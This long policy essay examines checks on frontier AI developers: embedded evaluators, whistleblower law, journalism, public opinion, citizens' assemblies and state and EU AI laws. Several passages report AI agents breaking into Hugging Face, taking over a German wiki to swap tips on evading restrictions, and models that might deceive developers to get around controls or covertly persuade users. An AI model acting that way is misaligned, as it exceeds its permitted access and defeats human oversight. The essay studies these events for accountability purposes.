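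Social ties may make evaluators more lenient, though METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public more than once. Anthropic's power to revoke access is a more serious problem. If METR published something very damaging, Anthropic could end the arrangement. Doing so would hurt Anthropic's reputation only if customers, investors or officials noticed and cared.

Bank supervision also shows that legal authority doesn't help if the people who hold it hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen the weaknesses but not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

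According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervision began as an agreement among banks and became binding only when legislators wrote it into law. Amodei proposed in November that legislation should include embedded evaluators. A law could stop a company from removing its evaluators, but it would need a separate provision on who can halt a training run when they find something alarming.

In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee can halt a release, so it would have both an evaluator's information and the authority to act on it. But Transluce will share its findings on internal-only models only with OpenAI and the committee, so the public could not tell whether the committee had ignored them.

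### What METR could not confirm

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had anyone inside the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the report's argument inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

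METR's 20 October review dealt with a harder subject, the risk that misaligned Anthropic models would cause a catastrophe in high-stakes use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Claude is one of the models under assessment, and the report includes its review of the assessment.

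In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training having worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

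Their agreement is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, a more capable successor may not be safe. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could not check the evidence behind Anthropic's account. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access, under older terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

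METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was limited in what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected its evidence.

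The same work led METR to disagree with Anthropic about whether the July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this, which is a good sign. But outsiders still have to trust either METR's judgement or Anthropic's, because most of the evidence that might settle the disagreement is secret.

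### Employees who speak up

Employees know things that evaluators would not think to ask about, and they are there when a decision is made, not weeks later. They also have more to lose by speaking out. Among the employees whom Dyck, Morse and Zingales could identify as having exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

OpenAI's exit agreements gave former staff a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he expected it to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

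Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares away. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take away their shares and released most of them from the promise.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also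 asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

By 2026 employees had become much more outspoken. In July more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic as the leader of a safety team, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

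Outsiders learn from these warnings what well-informed people believe, but little about any particular decision. A court or regulator could make little use of Hubinger's 10% figure. Knowing which test a company skipped and who decided to skip it would be more useful, but an employee who reveals that is far more likely to breach a confidentiality agreement.

Employees accused of passing information to outsiders can lose their jobs. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In an open letter quoted in *Fired OpenAI Safety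 Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), they denied mishandling information and wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI said that it had investigated, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed them over their safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company needs to keep some secrets, including the details of dangerous capabilities, and an employee can be sincere about safety and still break a justified rule. But even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if the company doesn't explain what the rule forbids. That fear could also make the embedded evaluators who arrived at OpenAI several weeks later less effective, since they rely on staff to tell them what they are missing.

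Owning shares in a company can keep employees quiet even if the company never threatens them. A researcher whose savings are mostly in Anthropic stock would lose money if a warning drove down the share price. Money can also encourage people to speak up. The American government pays people who report fraud against it part of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and such rewards are common, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

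### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the first American law to protect employees who report catastrophic risks from AI. A developer cannot punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no other law. The danger must be, roughly, an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also let employees report anonymously within the company and pass those reports on to their officers and directors.

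The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Wang, Korbak and Balesni may well have had such jobs, but someone who trained models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. The act also doesn't list journalists or independent evaluators among those to whom an employee can safely report. An employee who thinks METR should see a document is better protected if she sends it to the attorney general, whose office may be much less able to understand it.

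European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The employer has to prove that any later punishment was for something else. But the whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a breach of EU law. A researcher whose contract and office are in San Francisco would also struggle to get her job back through a European court.

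In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry. They could report violations of federal law and dangers to public safety or national security, and could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration.

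Anthropic's stock market listing may help in the meantime. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on investors, and the SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If a company told investors that it had tested a model properly when it had not, an employee who reported this might be protected and might also receive a reward. The law would not help if the company had described a dangerous decision honestly to investors.

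These laws work slowly. They can compensate someone a year or two after a dismissal, when the model in question will be several generations old. But they could matter sooner if people speak up earlier because they know the law protects them.

### What journalists add

Journalists can protect a source's name, compare several people's accounts and publish without the company's permission. The Vox articles on OpenAI's exit agreements show how well this can work. Piper had documents, so OpenAI could not plausibly deny the terms, and the company could fix the problem easily by giving up a power it had hardly used.

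The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman had a less definite result. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and obtained internal documents, including memos about Altman's conduct that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had compiled for fellow directors in 2023. Most of the employees who signed the letter demanding Altman's return that November had probably never seen these memos. Fuller evidence might have changed some of their minds, but it reached the public more than two years after they signed. Altman was still chief executive in November 2026.

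The New York Times was also late when it reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings. The report helps the public judge the company's leaders, and perhaps distrust their next assurance, but it appeared after the agents' break-ins, too late for anyone to prevent them by acting on the warnings. Reporters can rarely publish earlier when sources come forward only after something has gone wrong.

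Some misconduct by AI leaves traces that anyone can find. Nolan recounts how researchers discovered that OpenAI had kept quiet about an incident in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips on evading restrictions. Outsiders could detect this because it happened on somebody else's website, but they could not have detected misbehavior confined to OpenAI's own computers.

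People who leak to reporters choose what to leak. Several of the people who know most about Altman's earlier conduct now run or work for companies that compete with OpenAI. Their accounts may still be true, but a reader should give more weight to a document written at the time than to a rival's memory of a meeting. A company can be just as selective, and it can reward friendly reporters with interviews and early access to its products.

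Reporters also make mistakes, especially about technical tests and legal wording. Some of them, for example, made the White House accord sound binding. An evaluator with access to the records could correct an error about a model, unless the company redacted the correction.

Companies often answer reporters' questions, as OpenAI did when NPR asked about its evaluators, but they have no duty to. A legislative committee or a court can compel answers under oath, but it has to know what to ask, which it can learn from good reporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that journalists had a strong incentive to expose fraud mainly in large cases, where a scoop could build a reporter's reputation. A decision to shorten a safety test by two weeks probably won't attract the attention that a famous chief executive does, unless an employee who understands why the decision matters is willing to explain it.

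## Public sentiment as a check

People who read a newspaper's exposé of an AI company can cancel a subscription, turn down a job, sell shares or vote against a politician who protects the company, even though most of them have no right to question its chief executive or inspect its models. Any of these actions can hurt the people who control the company if enough people do it.

Public sentiment becomes a check on the people who control AI systems only when members of the public have an opinion, care enough about it, and act in a way that the controllers notice. Suppose a voter in Ohio thinks AI companies should slow down but chooses her senator because of the price of groceries. AI has low salience for her, meaning that it matters too little compared with other issues to affect her vote. Her neighbour lies awake worrying about AI but has never written to a politician or joined a campaign,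 so the senator can safely ignore both of them.

### What people think of AI

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken between 24 and 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Around eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

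The majority holds even when people can say they are not sure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question from February, to which 63% answered "too quickly", 19% said the pace was about right, 2% answered "too slowly" and 16% were not sure.

Many British people have doubts too. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June 2026 for a report by King's College London and Responsible AI UK, and 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use.

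Americans increasingly see AI as a political priority, but few do so yet. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% named it as a policy priority in September 2026, more than double the share in December but far below the shares for jobs and the cost of living. A majority also said they used AI at least once a day, so many of the industry's critics must also be regular customers.

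Voters who do care about AI may not know whom to vote for, and politicians have little to fear from voters who think the alternative is just as bad. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject, so the Democrats may not benefit much from that disapproval.

### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters get very different answers about slowing AI down depending on the alternative they offer. The four questions in the table below come from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), and Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

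| Poll | Choice, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly and risk mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | A pause in AI development and data centre construction, to allow time for safeguards | 63% favour |
| CNBC, October 2026, Trump's MAGA supporters only | Keep developing AI while Congress works on regulations, or pause | 55% keep developing, 27% pause |

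The wording of the Harris question strongly favours one answer, because hardly anyone wants a company to rush and make mistakes. The Wall Street Journal question, at least in Austin's summary, combines AI development with data centre construction and supplies a good reason for pausing both. Someone who objects only to a nearby data centre might well say yes. In the same poll, support for a pause was higher than support for immediate federal regulation, which 57% favoured.

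The CNBC question is the only one of the four that lets people choose regulation without a pause. The whole electorate might answer it differently from Trump's most committed supporters. But a pause is bound to look less attractive when people can choose regulation alone.

Support for data centres also falls when the question mentions a cost. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. By September 2026, support was low even when the question mentioned no price. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports 11% support and 65% opposition in a survey of 1,000 people.

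These polls are good evidence that most Americans want more caution, but much weaker evidence that a majority would choose a particular pause, with its drawbacks, over regulation without a pause. A chief executive who reads them closely could reasonably conclude that voters would welcome a safety law and wouldn't punish a company for continuing to train models in the meantime.

### Which harms move people to act

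People's biggest worries are not always the ones they act on. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they then were to do something about them. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores on the Lab's index:

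| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

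The scores rank the harms but do not measure how likely people are to act, so a score of 14 does not mean that people were a seventh as likely to march. The Lab had warned in its Manifund funding proposal that messages which work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anyone outside it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), an earlier American-style message test with 1,063 participants, also found that existential risk mobilised people least. But jobs ranked near the top in that test, along with harm to children, whereas the Lab's participants were much more willing to act on the environment than on jobs. The evidence that extinction ranks low is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular order among the other harms.

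Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction does so badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They find exponential change hard to imagine, so a warning that AI could run out of control within months sounds unbelievable. And a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue, so the listener feels powerless.

The essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition that more than 1,800 people signed against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition. Still, the petitioners had something nearby that they could realistically stop.

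Campaigners may also win people over without getting them to act. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) reported a trial with 3,493 UK adults. Texts showing that protest works had the smallest effect on attitudes to protest rights, but they were the only ones that increased clicks on a real petition or a tool for contacting an MP, by about two percentage points. In the same survey, 73% thought protest rarely or never makes a difference. The trial concerned protest law, but that belief is probably an obstacle for campaigns about AI too.

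This is a problem for anyone who hopes that the public will restrain the people who control AI. The decisions that most need a check are likely to make the fewest people angry in time. Giving a model a hidden loyalty, or starting to use a dangerous model inside the company, doesn't affect people's surroundings or bills in ways they would notice.

### Customers

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and complained bitterly. Within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers.

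Customer pressure was clearly the cause, since OpenAI had wanted to retire the model and had no other obvious reason to reverse itself so fast. But the customers were asking for the return of a model whose agreeableness worried safety researchers, not for more safety. Four months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered people too much. Customers can get a company to act quickly when they want a better product for themselves. OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when few people were choosing it.

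A boycott for everyone's benefit is harder to organise. A subscriber who cancels loses a useful tool, while one lost fee barely affects the company, so each subscriber would do better to leave the boycott to others. People also encounter AI through their employer, bank or doctor, where they don't choose the supplier. In the King's College London survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI.

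### Employees

Employees have more leverage. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

The employee protest almost certainly caused Google's 2018 decision not to renew its Project Maven contract. Google had hoped for more military work, and nothing else had made the contract less attractive. The wider public mattered mainly because press coverage embarrassed the company in front of people it wanted to recruit. But the programme continued, with Palantir and others taking over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

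Employees' power will shrink if AI does more of their work. Those who own valuable shares may also use that power to defend a profitable decision, as OpenAI's staff may have done in 2023.

### Investors

Protests can reduce a company's share price. Brayden King and Sarah Soule, in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), studied protests against American companies that The New York Times covered between 1962 and 1990. They found that share prices around the protests fell by an average of roughly 0.4% to 1% relative to what the market's movement would have predicted. The fall was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when the protest got more coverage. It was smaller when the press had already written a lot about the company, presumably because investors then had less to learn.

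That last result is discouraging for people who protest against frontier developers, which are among the most written-about companies in the world. Anthropic's shareholders also knew about its warnings of catastrophe before they bought shares. A 1% fall in the share price would cost Anthropic's founders money, but investors still could not outvote them.

Investors may have little to do with a company's change of mind, as in the case of Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition. In May 2019 some shareholders asked Amazon to stop selling it to governments unless the board decided that it did not harm civil rights. That proposal won 2.4% of the vote, and another, for an independent study of the risks, won about 27%. Amazon kept selling the software to the police.

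In June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and amid widespread protests against police racism, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year. It later extended the suspension indefinitely. IBM had abandoned its own general-purpose facial recognition two days before the suspension, and researchers had been publishing evidence for years that such software made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. Public pressure was very probably the main reason Amazon acted when it did. Investor votes did not force the decision, as investors had rejected the same demand a year before.

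### Voters

Campaigners sometimes give the public too much credit. San Francisco passed the first ban on facial recognition software in May 2019. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom the software had misidentified. Yet Waging Nonviolence (2025) recounts that his wrongful arrest became a rallying point for activists who forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. His case can't have caused the first ban, though it may have helped campaigns in other cities.

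Data centres are a better example of voters changing a decision about AI. Local officials have to approve many of these projects, and they live among the people who elect them. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Pennsylvania petition ended the project, and more than 800 community groups in 49 states are organising against others. The essay reports that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

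Local opposition was probably decisive in many of these cases, though projects also fail because of power shortages or lack of money. A delayed data centre may open a year later or in the next county. The opponents wanted to protect their water, electricity bills and countryside, not to restrain a controller. A shortage of computing power slows careful and reckless developers alike, and is no guide to which models they should keep off the market. The voters who have most affected the AI industry have therefore done so through planning decisions, which are several steps removed from any decision to train or release a model.

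### Whose preferences become policy

National politicians have more power over AI than a county planning board, but they are harder for ordinary voters to influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They compared the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups with what the government did. After accounting for the other two groups, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened less than half the time.

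If this is right, 86% support for safety standards does not guarantee a law. But critics have found serious problems with the stronger versions of the claim. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model explained little of what governments did and could make average citizens look powerless even if they had real influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the questions. On the 185 where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

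Average Americans often get what they want, although perhaps only because richer people want it too. Needing richer people's agreement may be less of an obstacle on AI than on taxes, since an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. But rich Americans are more likely to own shares in AI companies, and organised interests can block a change that most people at every income level support.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate takeovers. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters weren't paying attention. Managers knew the subject better than politicians did, sat on the committees that wrote the rules, and explained the issues to reporters who relied on them. These advantages mattered much less once voters started paying attention, because politicians then had to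 worry about votes.

The LessWrong essay combines these findings into a hopeful theory that Gilens and Page described quiet politics, and that votes can beat money when politics gets louder. Culpepper's work supports this theory, but Gilens and Page's does not directly. The policies they studied were all prominent enough for a national pollster to ask about, so most already had more public attention than a technical clause in an AI law. Gun control is another reason for caution, since Congress has rejected most of what Americans asked for in huge protests after school shootings.

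Strong public attention may also have little effect on technical details. Voters could force Congress to pass an AI safety law, then lose interest while companies and officials quietly settled which tests it required and who would carry them out. A strict-sounding law could barely restrain a controller if its exceptions were wide enough.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence those politicians. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group favours light national rules over a patchwork of state laws. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* puts its funds at $125 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million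 to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

The essay also counts 3,570 federal lobbyists registered to work on AI, although many of them probably represent hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI. It counts more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain with AI companies and their allies, who outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one.

The number of supported candidates who won would be a poor measure of what all this money achieved, because political donors like to back people who were going to win anyway. Experiments give a better idea of what campaign spending can do. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how people vote in a general election was zero. Persuasion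 worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

A super PAC therefore gets the most for its money in primaries, and it may not need to spend much there. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund, spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Porter lost, but she had already been behind in the polls, so the advertisements may not have changed the result. Still, other members of Congress could see what might happen to a critic of the industry, and if any of them kept quiet for that reason, it would not show up in election results.

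The influence of lobbying is no easier to measure. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often. Defenders of the status quo had a bigger advantage, because most proposals went nowhere. This helps AI developers, because the United States started with few federal rules on AI. They can get most of what they want if Congress does nothing, which may happen for reasons unrelated to their donations. Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage.

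The money didn't make AI popular. Two weeks before the November midterms, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). If the industry gained anything, it more likely made politicians cautious than won over voters.

### Should the public decide?

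The best argument for public control is that everyone bears the risk. A surgeon needs a patient's consent before a dangerous operation, even if the surgeon is right to recommend it. Nobody can get consent from eight billion people before a training run, so the nearest thing to it is a collective decision they had some part in making. Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people having agency. Even if Altman is right about the benefits, how much danger to accept for them is partly a question of values, and knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to answer it for other people.

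One reply is that most people don't know enough about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI*, a 2025 research review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, found that awareness of AI was uneven and feelings about it were mixed. It would be absurd to decide by majority vote whether a particular model could help someone make a virus. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions, and that ignorant voters violate it just as an ignorant jury violates a defendant's rights.

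Voters can decide, through their representatives, that no company should run more than a certain risk of mass death without permission, and leave specialists to judge the virology and measure the risk. Experts aren't obviously better placed than voters to make that value judgment. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them, and these experts disagree sharply about how dangerous the models are.

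Volatility is a limited problem because people's views on AI have been steadier than the issue's salience. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in the Pew poll in February and the AP-NORC poll in September, while salience more than doubled in nine months. Public attention could therefore disappear just as quickly, and a developer could wait for a war or a recession before making an unpopular decision. Unlike a protest movement, which has to keep people angry, a law or a permanent institution can preserve a demand after people have stopped thinking about it.

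Manipulation is the hardest objection to answer, because AI companies now make tools for it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament by more than ten percentage points. One of the studies compared eight persuasion strategies, which raised signing by 16 to 24 points, though some of them produced no significant change in support for the petition's aims.

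In these experiments, an AI system got people to act on a cause without strengthening their belief in it. If campaigns use such systems widely, politicians can no longer treat petition signatures as good evidence of what voters think. A developer that used its own assistant to defend the company could reach more people in a day than a campaign group could in years. The experiments don't show that any developer has done this. Outsiders could check by asking the assistant about AI regulation thousands of times, but seeing what it told particular users in long private conversations would be much harder.

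This objection doesn't favour leaving the decision to controllers, because a company that can mislead the public about its models can also mislead the public about how well it restrains itself. The risk of such deception is a reason to provide independent information, protect public debate from covert persuasion, and be suspicious of a surge of public enthusiasm for giving a company more freedom.

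### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly deals with some of these problems. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred people by lot, so that they resemble the population in age, sex, education and so on. The members hear from experts and advocates over several weekends, question them, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. Members become much better informed than typical voters, and lobbyists can't know in advance whom to approach.

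Soon after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he returned, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas proposed a representative assembly for AI in *We need to democratize AI*. They argue that the board lost partly because it lacked legitimacy. An assembly that gave its reasons in public, and could plausibly claim to represent everyone affected, would have been harder to dismiss.

Even with public legitimacy, OpenAI's board might have lost, because employees would still have had financial reasons to want Altman back. Legitimacy would have helped most with people outside the company, such as officials who could have put pressure on Microsoft.

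Assemblies elsewhere have had influence when a government bound itself to respond to their advice. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, parliament called a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The members, who had deliberated for months, had no way to make him keep the promise.

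The British campaign group Pull The Plug (*Let People Control AI*) planned a march through London for 5 December 2026, followed by a public meeting on the results of what it calls the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI. No law requires ministers or AI companies to respond to those results. Parliament could change that by giving such an assembly the right to question a developer and receive a public, reasoned reply before a model is released. The assembly still could not halt the release, but a company that ignored it would have to explain why to people who had read the evidence.

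## Legislatures, regulators and courts

A company that breaks a law can lose money, and a judge can order it to stop, whereas one that ignores a citizens' assembly loses only some goodwill. A law can also bind every developer in a country. But officials can enforce only the duties that legislators have written, and by December 2026 the American laws aimed at frontier developers mostly required them to publish and report information.

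### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by its release. It must also summarize for the state any catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

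The act defines those incidents narrowly. Most categories require that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a developer could plausibly argue that it didn't have to report a similar break-in.

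New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers.

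The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
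| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Power to halt a release | None | None | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

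California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, only about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. No fine under either law appears to have become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's powers were then only four months old, and the Commission had taken two years to fine Elon Musk's social network X under a different digital law.

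The Commission's power over releases is the only one of its kind in the table, but developers can still release a model in Europe without anyone's approval. If the Commission then finds a serious systemic risk, it can request that the developer withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The developer could comply by withdrawing the model only in Europe, where Meta withheld some of its models in 2024. That would protect Europeans from misuse by local customers, but not from an AI agent that breaks into their computers from a data centre in Texas.

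### Congress in autumn 2026

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed a federal AI Safety Board. Developers would have had to give it access to their models 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. An earlier Warner bill would have given the National Security Agency a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The fine for not complying would have started at $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

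Forty-five days is long enough to find a problem and delay a launch, if someone who learns of the problem can order the delay. This was not tested because the Senate did not pass the bill. On 29 September, the day the White House accord was signed, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

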